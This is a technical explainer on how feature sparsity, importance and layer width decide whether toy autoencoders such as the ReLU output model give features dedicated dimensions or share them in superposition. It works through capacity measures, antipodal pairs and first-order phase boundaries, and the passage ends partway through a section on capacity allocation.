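# Dedicated or shared neurons: how feature sparsity and layer width decide

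## What dedication and sharing mean, and how they are measured

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. Where a layer treats the entries of that list one at a time, usually by applying a simple function to each, the entries are called neurons. People who study what trained networks compute would like every neuron to represent one recognisable property of the input. A neuron that responds to a single property is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons in the early layers are nearly monosemantic, responding to curves and little else. Other neurons are polysemantic, apparently including most of those in large language models.

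Such a property is usually called a feature, but features are hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of the vocabulary here, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They had the third in mind when writing, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. The small models below avoid this difficulty because the experimenter builds the input out of features, one per coordinate.

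Networks seem mostly to represent features as directions. A layer's state is then the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. A layer of m numbers has room for at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but there may be many more than m features worth representing. With dedication, up to m features each get a direction orthogonal to all the others, and the remaining features are not represented. With sharing, more than m features get directions, so the directions overlap and a readout of one feature also picks up traces of others. These traces are called interference, and representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Sharing is more workable in high-dimensional spaces because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

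### Five features in two dimensions

In the smallest instructive case, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features, each a single number, into two dimensions and then recover all five. The features differed in importance, meaning how much an error on each one counted in training. From one network to the next, they also changed how often the features occurred.

When the features were dense, meaning active on every input, the trained network gave each of the two most important features its own orthogonal dimension and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented all but the least important feature. The four formed two antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. At 90%, the network represented all five features, arranged as a regular pentagon.

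An antipodal pair works because, after the readout, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative output with zero. Suppose one feature of the pair is active with value 0.7 and its partner is absent. The readout gives 0.7 for the active feature and −0.7 for the partner, and the ReLU turns the −0.7 into zero, the correct value. Recovery fails only when both features are active, because their values then partly cancel. If the features are independent and each is present on 20% of inputs, this happens on 4% of inputs.

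In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°, so a feature active with value 1 adds 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the two features beyond them. The ReLU removes the negative values but not the positive ones. The trained networks also used a slightly negative offset on every output, which can remove those positive values but also lowers the values that should come through. To get shapes this regular in a related experiment with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

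### The model and its data

The network behind these pictures is the ReLU output model, and most of the theory and many of the sweeps on this subject use it or a close variant. It takes an input x with n entries, one per feature, and computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, h is the narrow layer with its m numbers, and b is a list of n offsets, or biases. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading back, so there is never any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Written out for a single feature, the value that enters the ReLU is

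‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference, which vanishes when W_i is orthogonal to every other active feature's vector. For a feature with no vector, the bias provides a constant estimate, which is best set to the feature's average value. A negative bias discards small positive interference when a feature is in superposition.

Training minimises a weighted squared error,

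L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i is a plain multiplier on feature i's error. Only relative importance matters, since multiplying all the I_i by the same number rescales the loss and leaves the best W where it was.

In the synthetic data, each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the features are independent and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and say an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural. The task is narrower than what layers in real networks do, because the model stores and reproduces values without computing anything from them.

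Superposition in this setting needs both rare features and a nonlinear readout, which the final ReLU provides. Without the ReLU the model is linear, and a linear model gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions. It learns the m most important features, much as principal component analysis would, regardless of sparsity.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use the same architecture with equal importances and active values between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The different range doesn't interfere with comparisons, because doubling every input and bias doubles every output and multiplies the loss by four, so the best W stays the same.

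### Density, active features and width

Authors describe how rare features are in two ways, and the two are easy to confuse. Density, p, is the probability that a given feature is active on a given input, so p = 1 − S. The mean number of active features, Ē, counts how many are active at once. When all features are equally frequent,

Ē = n·p and p = Ē/n

In the five-feature example, 80% sparsity means a density of 0.2 and an average of one active feature per input, while 90% sparsity means an average of 0.5. The main experiment of Guo and colleagues has 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, so the density is 0.005 and the sparsity is 99.5%.

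At a given density p, the mean number of active features grows with the total number of features, n. At p = 0.1, a set of five features has 0.5 active on average, and a set of 400 has 40. Density determines how often two particular features are active together, which for independent features happens with probability p². The mean number of active features determines how many sources of interference reach a readout at once. A result stated in one of these quantities can be converted to the other only if n is known.

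Width, m, is the number of dimensions in the narrow layer, and the compression ratio, n/m, is the number of features in the data per dimension. The ratio is 2.5 in the five-feature example. Elhage and colleagues also used 20 features with 5 dimensions and 80 with 20, both a ratio of 4, and 400 features with 30 dimensions, a ratio of about 13. The number of features the trained model represents must be measured separately.

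### A dedicated dimension is not a dedicated neuron

The coordinate axes of h have no special meaning in the ReLU output model. Replacing W by OW, where O is any rotation matrix, leaves the output unchanged for every input because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The loss is also unchanged, so training does not favor one rotation over another. The model therefore does not support calling the m entries of h neurons or reading the dense solution as "two features, two neurons".

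In two dimensions, features with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each lie on their own axis. Rotating both by 45° turns the vectors into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both coordinates now respond to both features. Someone who looked only at the coordinates would report two polysemantic neurons, even though the features are still orthogonal and don't interfere with each other.

A layer whose axes do matter has a privileged basis. This usually happens because an activation function is applied to each entry of the layer, which treats the axes differently from all other directions and makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks have a privileged basis, but the word embeddings do not. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis,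 so the ReLU output model has no neurons in this sense, though its dimensions can still be dedicated. Variants such as their ReLU hidden layer model do have neurons, because they apply the activation function to h as well.

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are therefore different things, although early papers sometimes conflated them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two causes of polysemanticity: orthogonal vectors rotated away from the axes, and vectors that overlap. Either way, each neuron receives input from more than one feature. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons in a layer with a privileged basis, because if the layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron must respond to several of them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly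 defines superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons. Its definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind recovers each feature to within a stated error.

### Capacity: how much of a dimension a feature has

The simplest measurement is the length of a feature's vector, ‖W_i‖. In trained models, it tends to be near 1 for a represented feature and near 0 for an unrepresented one. Length doesn't measure sharing, because the vectors of an antipodal pair are as long as those of two dedicated features.

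Capacity puts length and overlap together. In the notation of Scherlis and colleagues,

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, i included. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity as "feature dimensionality", in the form ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)² with Ŵ_i the vector scaled to length 1; multiplying top and bottom by ‖W_i‖² gives the expression above. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, write it in terms of the matrix M = WᵀW, as M_ii² / (M²)_ii, which is the convenient form for a computer. Capacity lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself.

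When all vectors have length 1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 plus the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the vector and each of the others.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to all others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + (−1)² = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2·(−1/2)² = 3/2 | 2/3 |
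| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3·(−1/3)² = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2·(0.31)² + 2·(−0.81)² = 5/2 | 2/5 |

In each row the capacity equals the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The same rule gives 3/8 for the square antiprism, an arrangement of eight points on a sphere in three dimensions that also appeared in the trained models. A triangle gives each feature more capacity than an antipodal pair does, but it fits only three features in two dimensions, where two pairs would fit four.

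A vector of negligible length has almost no capacity unless it is orthogonal to every other vector. If feature i's vector has length ε, and s is the total squared overlap between its direction and the other vectors, the formula becomes ε² / (ε² + s). With ε = 0.1 and s = 1, the capacity is just under 0.01. At length zero the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0 by convention. If a nonzero vector is orthogonal to all the others, s is zero and the capacity is 1, however short the vector is. This can happen only if the represented features do not span the whole layer, so it is safer to read length and capacity together.

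Capacity also has a statistical meaning. For uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and equal variance, C_i is the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout, taken before bias and ReLU. The linear readout therefore accounts for half the variance of a feature in an antipodal pair, which has capacity 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that as features get sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers both members of a pair with a vanishing share of the variance unexplained, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. So a capacity of 1/2 doesn't mean that half the information is lost. Capacity describes the geometry, but how well the features can be read back also depends on the decoder and the sparsity.

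### Why the capacities cannot exceed the width

Capacities obey a budget. Whatever the weights,

Σ_i C_i ≤ m

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the values C_i add up to at most m. For each feature i, they list its dot products with all n features and scale the list to length 1. The square of entry i in the scaled list is C_i. All n lists lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because each is a combination of the m rows of W. Entry i of a unit vector in that subspace is at most the length of coordinate axis i's orthogonal projection onto the subspace. The squared lengths of the n projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

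In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, five features share three dimensions, and their capacities sum to 3, the most that three dimensions allow. The features labelled rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and each has capacity 2/3. Heads and tails form an antipodal pair on the remaining axis, and each has capacity 1/2. Changing the lengths within a group can shift the shares without changing the total. If one member of an antipodal pair has length 1 and the other length a, their capacities are 1/(1 + a²) and a²/(1 + a²), which still sum to 1.

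The total capacity can also be less than the number of dimensions. Two unit vectors 45° apart in a plane have a capacity of 2/3 each, for a total of 4/3, although the plane has two dimensions and each feature could have had its own. Trained models mostly avoid this shortfall. Elhage and colleagues found that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions when the features are packed efficiently, and Ivanov and colleagues also observed saturated capacity in their toy models.

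In the 45° example, a capacity of 2/3 understates what the layer holds, because a decoder free to use any linear map, not just Wᵀ, would separate the two features perfectly. Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition that first stretches the space until the vectors are evenly spread in all directions. Both features then score 1, and in general the total equals m whenever W has full rank. Guo and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the leverage score, and note that it is an upper bound on the ordinary capacity. The alternative definition agrees with the ordinary one when the ordinary capacities add up to m, which is a reason not to worry much about the choice in well-trained toy models. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which definition suits realistic networks.

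### Counting the represented features

Sweeps over many models need one number per model. Elhage and colleagues use dimensions per feature,

D* = m / ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature vectors (the squared Frobenius norm). If represented features have length about 1 and the rest about 0, then ‖W‖² is roughly the number of represented features, and D* is the average share of a dimension that each of them gets. It is 1 when every represented feature has a dimension of its own and 1/2 when all of them sit in antipodal pairs.

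D* is an average, so its value may not match any individual feature. For the hand game and the coin together, it is 3/5, which lies between the triangle's 2/3 and the pair's 1/2. Measuring each feature's capacity separately shows the two groups. D* also relies on the assumption that lengths are 1. In the pentagon solutions, they differ from 1 because training adjusts them to compensate for the negative bias, and this shifts the count.

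Guo and colleagues count differently. With s_i for the length ‖W_i‖, they compute the participation ratio

r = (Σ_i s_i²)² / Σ_i s_i⁴

If k vectors have the same length and the others are zero, r is exactly k. Short vectors add little to r. For example, four vectors of length 1 and one of length 0.1 give r ≈ 4.02. Doubling every length multiplies ‖W‖² by four but does not change r, so r works as a count when represented features have similar lengths, even if those lengths are not 1.

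Comparing r with the width m tests for sharing. If r is at most m, the represented features could all be orthogonal, but if r is greater than m, some of them must overlap. Comparing r with the number of features n tests for completeness. The representation is full if r = n and partial if r is less than n, in which case some features have vectors of zero or near-zero length. A model can be in superposition and partial at the same time. At 80% sparsity, for example, the five-feature network represented four features in two dimensions and left out the fifth.

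### Fractional capacity without superposition

All of these measures tend to mislead when features are dense and equally important. Suppose every feature is active on every input, with independent values of the same variance σ². Let WᵀW be an orthogonal projection P onto an m-dimensional subspace, and let the biases supply the average values. Before the ReLU, the expected squared error on feature i is then σ²(1 − P_ii). The feature's capacity is exactly P_ii, because P² = P. The diagonal entries of P sum to m, so the total error is σ²(n − m) for every choice of subspace.

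One such subspace lies along the feature axes and gives m features a capacity of 1 and the rest 0. Another is tilted equally to all the axes and gives every feature a capacity of m/n. Both have the same loss, as does every subspace between them, so training does not favor the aligned one and generally reaches some mixture. Every feature then has a fractional capacity, but the network gains nothing by sharing, because it still keeps only m numbers out of n, each a blend of features. The losses are exactly equal for a linear readout, and the ReLU changes them only where a reconstructed value would otherwise be negative.

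When five features are dense and equally important, sharing two dimensions among them can work exactly as well as dedicating the dimensions to two of the features. Shrinking the vectors of the regular pentagon from length 1 to 0.63, the square root of 2/5, achieves this because the result is an orthogonal projection. Capacity doesn't depend on overall scale, so each feature's capacity is 2/5 in both pentagons.

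| Weights, five features in two dimensions | Capacities | ‖W‖² | m/‖W‖² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dedicated, three unrepresented | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one unrepresented | 1/2 four times, 0 | 4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Pentagon, length 1 | 2/5 five times | 5 | 2/5 | 5 |
| Pentagon, length 0.63 | 2/5 five times | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The participation ratio cannot separate the two pentagons either, since it also ignores scale. Guo and colleagues apply it only to sparse inputs, where the problem does not arise. Dimensions per feature does separate them. Elhage and colleagues chose it partly because ‖W‖² does not depend on whether the model has aligned with individual features, so it remains meaningful when features are dense. Their scatter plot of individual capacities shows clusters at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 but none at 1, where dedicated features should appear. They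 attribute the missing cluster to the same lack of alignment, since a feature's own direction has no advantage over any other when features are dense.

Unequal importance breaks the tie, because the loss before the ReLU becomes σ² Σ_i I_i (1 − P_ii). The P_ii sum to m, so the loss is lowest when P_ii is 1 for each of the m most important features. This is why the dense network in the five-feature example, where the features differed in importance, had two cleanly dedicated dimensions.

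The recovery half of Shi and colleagues' definition also rules out the shrunken pentagon. They measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. When all five features are always active, the shrunken pentagon explains 40% of each feature's variance. That adds up to two features' worth, the same as two dedicated dimensions would recover.

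## When two features should share one dimension

With a linear readout, spreading a dimension over several equally important features does no better than dedicating it to one of them. Elhage and colleagues explain this, and why the ReLU changes the result, by separating the loss into two parts, feature benefit and interference.

### Feature benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

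L ∼ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted this expression from work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks with Gaussian inputs. The first sum, the feature benefit, adds the full importance I_i to the loss for a feature with no vector and nothing for a feature whose vector has length 1. The second sum is the interference. Its dot products are squared, so an overlap adds the same amount to the loss whether it is positive or negative.

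In the smallest case, two equally important features have weights w₁ and w₂ on a single dimension. With q = w₁² + w₂², the loss simplifies to 1 + (1 − q)², which has a minimum of 1 whenever q = 1. The weights (1, 0) dedicate the dimension to one feature and (0.71, −0.71) split it evenly, and both give a loss of 1. The weights (1, −1) represent both features at full length but give a loss of 2, because interference adds more loss than representing the second feature removes. If the features differ in importance, dedicating the dimension to the more important one gives the lowest loss.

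Density does not affect this. When features are independent and equally sparse, and the biases supply their averages, changing the density multiplies every feature's variance by the same factor, so the best weights do not change. The notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* shows both outcomes in trained linear models with two features and one dimension. When the features were dense and equally important, the direction of W varied between runs with little change in the error. When one feature was a tenth as important as the other, W pointed along the more important feature and the bias supplied the average of the other. Making each feature absent from 80% of inputs did not change this second solution, except that the bias was closer to zero.

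A linear model's loss falls only slowly as width increases. *The Persian Rug* (2024) notes that for identical, independent features, the loss falls linearly with the number of dimensions, because each added dimension removes one feature's worth of error. Adding a nonlinearity without superposition doesn't reduce the loss much further. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) finds that when the activation function is an odd power, the best loss without superposition is of the same order as the best linear loss.

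This argument, like the rest of this section, assumes that the features are independent. When features are correlated, the principal components that a linear model keeps can each mix many features, so the features' directions overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders on 12 features correlated in a circular pattern. With fewer than six dimensions, even the autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in the circle given by the top principal components. With six or more, it arranged them in antipodal pairs instead.

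### What the ReLU changes

Suppose exactly one feature is active, with value 1. With the ReLU on the output, the loss added up over the possible choices of that feature is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

The two parts are still feature benefit and interference, but the sign of an overlap now matters. As in the antipodal pairs of the five-feature example, negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active, but positive interference still adds loss unless a negative bias removes it. For the weights (1, −1), the interference term drops from 2 in the linear model to 0.

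The saving doesn't extend to inputs with several active features, so its value depends on how common those are. Elhage and colleagues group the loss by the number of active features:

L = Σ_k pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ L_k

Here L_k is the loss added up over all the ways of choosing k active features out of n. The term L_0 covers the empty input and only penalises positive biases. For two features the sum is

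L = (1 − p)² L_0 + p(1 − p) L_1 + p² L_2

Representing a second feature mostly reduces L_1, the loss when that feature is active alone, while an antipodal pair adds error only to L_2, the loss when both features are active. The weight on L_2 is p/(1 − p) times the weight on L_1, where p is the feature density. The two weights are equal at a density of 0.5, but the weight on L_2 is a ninth as large at 0.1 and about a hundredth as large at 0.01.

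With many features, L_1 dominates the sum only if the mean number of active features is small. Among 20 features with a density of 0.1, about 61% of inputs have two or more active. But most of those inputs cause no interference within a given antipodal pair, because each member overlaps only with its partner, and the partner is active on 10% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues observe that features in trained models are often arranged so that each interferes with only a few others. In such an arrangement, the loss from sharing depends far more on the density p than on the mean number of active features.

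### The smallest case in full

The boundary for two features and one dimension can be worked out by hand, and the calculation here is the writer's own. It assumes that the features are independent, with importances 1 and r. Each is active with probability p (its density), and its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1. The calculation compares two strategies. The first gives one feature the whole dimension, with weight 1 and no bias, and drops the other. The second stores both as an antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1 and zero biases. These weights stay fixed for now.

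Dropping a feature leaves a constant output, which is best set to the feature's average, p/2. The expected squared error is then the feature's variance. The mean of the square is p/3, and subtracting the square of the mean gives

p/3 − p²/4

times the importance of the dropped feature. A general formula that Guo and colleagues give for the loss of an unrepresented feature agrees with this for uniform values. The kept feature comes through exactly, so there is no other cost. With r below 1, the second feature is the one to drop.

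For the antipodal pair, the layer holds h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the layer holds 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4. In general both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two independent uniform values has probability density 2(1 − t) at t, and its mean square is

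∫₀¹ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are active with probability p², which makes the loss of the pair p²(1 + r)/6.

For r up to 1, sharing wins when

p²(1 + r)/6 < r(p/3 − p²/4), that is, when p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

When r is 1 or more, the first feature is the one to drop, and the condition becomes p < 4/(5 + 2r). The threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, when the features are equally important, and it falls to 0.16 at both r = 0.1 and r = 10. When r is very small, the threshold is close to 2r, so a feature with a hundredth of the other's importance is worth storing only at densities below about 0.02. For a given density, the same inequality gives the range of importances over which sharing is better.

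| Density p | Sharing wins for r between |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 and 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 and 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 and 198 |

Sharing a dimension can lower the loss without recovering both features well. At density p, the pair leaves a fraction 2p/(4 − 3p) of each feature's variance unexplained. At a density of 4/7, this fraction is exactly one half, so the layer gets two half-recovered features instead of one perfect feature and one missing one. The fraction falls to 12% at a density of 0.2 and to 5% at 0.1.

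The threshold also depends on how strongly features fire. Shi and colleagues work through the same case for features that are either 0 or 1. When both are on, they cancel completely, so sharing gives the pair a loss of 2p². Dropping one feature and outputting zero for it gives a loss of p, so sharing is better below a density of 1/2. If the output for the dropped feature is its average instead, as in the calculation above, the loss from dropping is only p − p² and the threshold falls to 1/3. On/off features interfere more than uniform ones, where the smaller value is often close to zero, so they have to be rarer before sharing is better.

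### Letting the weights and biases move

Training can produce weights other than 1 and −1. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, solved the two-feature case with free weights, equal importance and no biases. The antipodal pair gives the lowest loss at sparsities above 0.418, or densities below 0.582, which is very close to the 4/7 threshold for fixed weights. The competing solution no longer dedicates the dimension to one feature, because there is no bias to supply the other feature's average. Instead, it gives both features the same weight, 0.71, so that both outputs equal the average of the two values. Its loss is again p/3 − p²/4. The threshold shifts slightly because the pair's best weights at the boundary are about ±1.06 instead of ±1.

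Free biases matter more, at least when the features are equally important. With weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and both biases set to p/2, the loss before the ReLU is exactly that of dropping one feature, as in the linear tie. The ReLU then replaces negative outputs with zero, which is always closer to the true value, since feature values cannot be negative. Some outputs are negative at every density p below 1, so by this calculation, again the writer's own, opposite directions give a lower loss than dropping a feature at all those densities. The advantage is tiny for dense features, about 0.3% of the loss at a density of 0.8 with these weights.

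The simple formula is more accurate when the two features differ in importance. At r = 0.1, letting the pair's weights vary while its biases stay at zero raises the threshold only from 0.16 to about 0.17. So 4/7 is best read as the density below which the plain ±1 pair is worth using, and the formula as a good guide to where a much less important feature starts to share.

### The trained diagram

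Elhage and colleagues compared a calculation of this kind with trained networks. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination of importance and density, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the length of the second feature's vector and its overlap with the first feature's.

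The plot has three regions. When features are dense, the network does not represent the extra feature if it is the less important one, and gives it the dimension in place of the first feature if it is the more important one. When features are sparse and of comparable importance, they share the dimension, and the range of importances that count as comparable widens as density falls. Elhage and colleagues also drew a theoretical diagram by computing the loss of the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) and colouring each point by which weights had the lowest loss. The diagram shows the same three regions with sharp boundaries. By the formulas above, the shared region covers the plot's whole range of importances at densities below 0.16.

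The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeated the exercise without biases, for importances from 0 to 5. Its trained diagram was noisy and did not perfectly match the theoretical one, but the regions were recognisable. The post also added a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is common in training. The penalty for the weights (1, −1) is twice that for (1, 0), so the shared region shrank as the penalty grew. At high sparsity with a strong penalty, the best network represented neither feature, because the benefit of representing a feature falls in proportion to its density while the penalty stays the same. Greater sparsity therefore doesn't always favour sharing in a network trained with such a penalty.

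### Three features in two dimensions

A second dimension changes which features end up sharing. Elhage and colleagues ran the experiment again with three features in two dimensions, where the third is the extra feature and the other two have importance 1. They described each candidate solution by the direction of the input that W maps to zero. Ignoring the extra feature means mapping [0, 0, 1] to zero. An antipodal pair of the second and third features maps [0, 1, 1] to zero, because equal values of the two cancel. With the fixed weights and the formulas of the two-feature case, the four candidates have these losses:

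| Direction mapped to zero | Extra feature | Other two features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | Ignored | Both dedicated | r(p/3 − p²/4) |
| [1, 0, 0] | Dedicated | One dedicated, one ignored | p/3 − p²/4 |
| [0, 1, 1] | Shares with one of them | One shares, one dedicated | p²(1 + r)/6 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Dedicated | Share with each other | p²/3 |

The post *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* uses an example input with the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. In the third solution, the first feature has its own axis and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis, so the layer holds 0.2 and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The outputs are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the first feature is exact and the other two are each too low by 0.6.

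For r below 1, the best option is either the first or the third row, and the boundary between them is still p = 4r/(2 + 5r). For r above 1, the extra feature has its own dimension at every density. The other two share a dimension when the density is below 4/7, and one of them is dropped when it is above 4/7. With r = 10 and a density of 0.1, the extra feature shares in a layer of one dimension but has its own dimension in a layer of two. The additional width goes first to the most important feature, and the features that share are the ones whose errors matter least.

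Elhage and colleagues left a fifth candidate out of this comparison, the triangle, in which all three features overlap. The equilateral triangle is not optimal under the assumptions used here, although elsewhere in the paper they call it optimal for three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. With vectors of length 1 and zero biases, the triangle's loss is p²(3 + p)/8, which is higher at every density than the p²/3 of a pair plus a dedicated feature. A triangle avoids the severe collisions of an antipodal pair, but it has three pairs of features that can collide instead of one. Adjusting lengths and biases changes these losses only by amounts of order p³, so the ranking stays the same for sufficiently sparse features but could reverse for dense ones.

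### Why the boundary is called first-order

Each candidate solution has a loss that varies smoothly with density and importance. The best achievable loss is the lowest of these curves, and two of them cross at a boundary. In the two-feature case with equal importance and the fixed weights, the curves p²/3 and p/3 − p²/4 cross at p = 4/7, where both equal 0.109. As density increases past this point, the best loss stays continuous, but its slope drops abruptly from 0.38 to 0.05 per unit of density. The best weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the capacities from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1 and 0.

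Physicists call a transition first-order when the first derivative of the relevant quantity is discontinuous, and Elhage and colleagues use the term in this sense for the crossing in their theoretical diagram. By "phase change" they mean only a discontinuous change, without the limit of infinitely many particles that physics usually requires. They found another example with five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, at a density of 0.05. As they made one feature rarer, the pentagon first deformed smoothly. Once that feature was about 2.5 times less frequent than the others, the best arrangement became two antipodal pairs with the rare feature left out. The plotted loss curves of the two arrangements cross at this change. Guo and colleagues, however, find a continuous change with thousands of features, where the fraction represented reaches 1 continuously as the layer widens.

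Just past a first-order boundary, the solution that was best remains a local minimum. In Gerraty's exact landscape, the boundary is at a sparsity of 0.418, but the antipodal pair and the solution with two equal weights are both local minima at every sparsity strictly between 0 and 1. A training run that starts near the worse one can therefore settle there, though close to the boundary its loss is only slightly higher than the best solution's.

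## How limited capacity is divided among features

Comparing candidate solutions one by one works for two or three features, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly after that. Scherlis and colleagues instead ask how to divide m units of capacity among n features, with at most one unit per feature, to minimize the loss.

### Equal marginal benefits

Many weight matrices give the same capacities. In one dimension, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give two features a capacity of 1/2, but their losses differ in the ReLU output model. Scherlis and colleagues therefore define the loss of an allocation, L(C₁, …, C_n), as the lowest loss possible with those capacities. The marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is −∂L/∂C_i, the fall in loss per unit of extra capacity.

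At the optimum, every feature with a fractional capacity has the same marginal benefit, θ. If one had a higher marginal benefit than another, moving a little capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. A feature with capacity 1 can have a marginal benefit above θ because it cannot receive any more capacity, and a feature with capacity 0 can have one below θ because it has none to give up. This would explain why Elhage and colleagues saw features with a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

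Equal marginal benefits do not guarantee that sharing is best. If each feature has diminishing returns, meaning its marginal benefit falls as its own capacity grows, the balance is stable, because any transfer makes capacity worth more in the feature that loses it than in the one that gains it. If the marginal benefit rises with capacity, the first small transfer makes the next one more valuable, and the loss keeps falling until one of the two features reaches 0 or 1. Since the total capacity m is a whole number, a single feature cannot be left with a fraction. Increasing returns therefore eliminate sharing by pushing every capacity to 0 or 1.

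### Two assumptions

The argument holds for any capacity formula, as long as extra capacity never raises the loss and each allocation within the budget can be achieved by some weight matrix.

Any allocation that uses the whole budget can provably be realised. Suppose three features in two dimensions are to have capacities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Their shortfalls from 1 are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 1 and so can be the squared entries of a unit vector. Projecting the three feature axes onto the plane orthogonal to that vector gives three vectors with the required capacities. Scherlis and colleagues prove every other case by splitting one feature's capacity between two features and by replacing capacities with their shortfalls. However, the construction also fixes the vectors' relative lengths, because squared length is proportional to capacity. A model that needs other lengths may be able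 to realise an allocation only at a high loss.

Extra capacity never raises the loss in the quadratic model below, but the evidence for the ReLU output model is indirect. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 equally important features, at 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with two runs of each combination. The capacities added up to approximately the width throughout, with a slight shortfall at high sparsity. If extra capacity often raised the loss, trained networks would probably leave much more of it unused. The slight shortfall is unsurprising, because interference between very rare features adds so little to the loss that using the last bit of capacity would barely reduce it.

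### A task with explicit curves

To calculate the marginal benefits, Scherlis and colleagues changed the task. Their network does not reproduce its input but computes a single number, the weighted sum of squares

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. Each of the m neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output is the sum of the m squares plus a bias. With n neurons, each could square one input and the answer would be exact. With one neuron for two inputs, the network computes

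(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The two squares belong to the target, but the product x₁x₂ does not.

The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their fourth moment, k = E[x⁴], is then the kurtosis, a standard measure of how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. With the bias at its best value, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

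The first sum is the error in the true correlations, which are those between the target and each x_i². The second sum comes from correlations between the output and products that the target does not contain, such as x₁x₂. Scherlis and colleagues call these hallucinated correlations.

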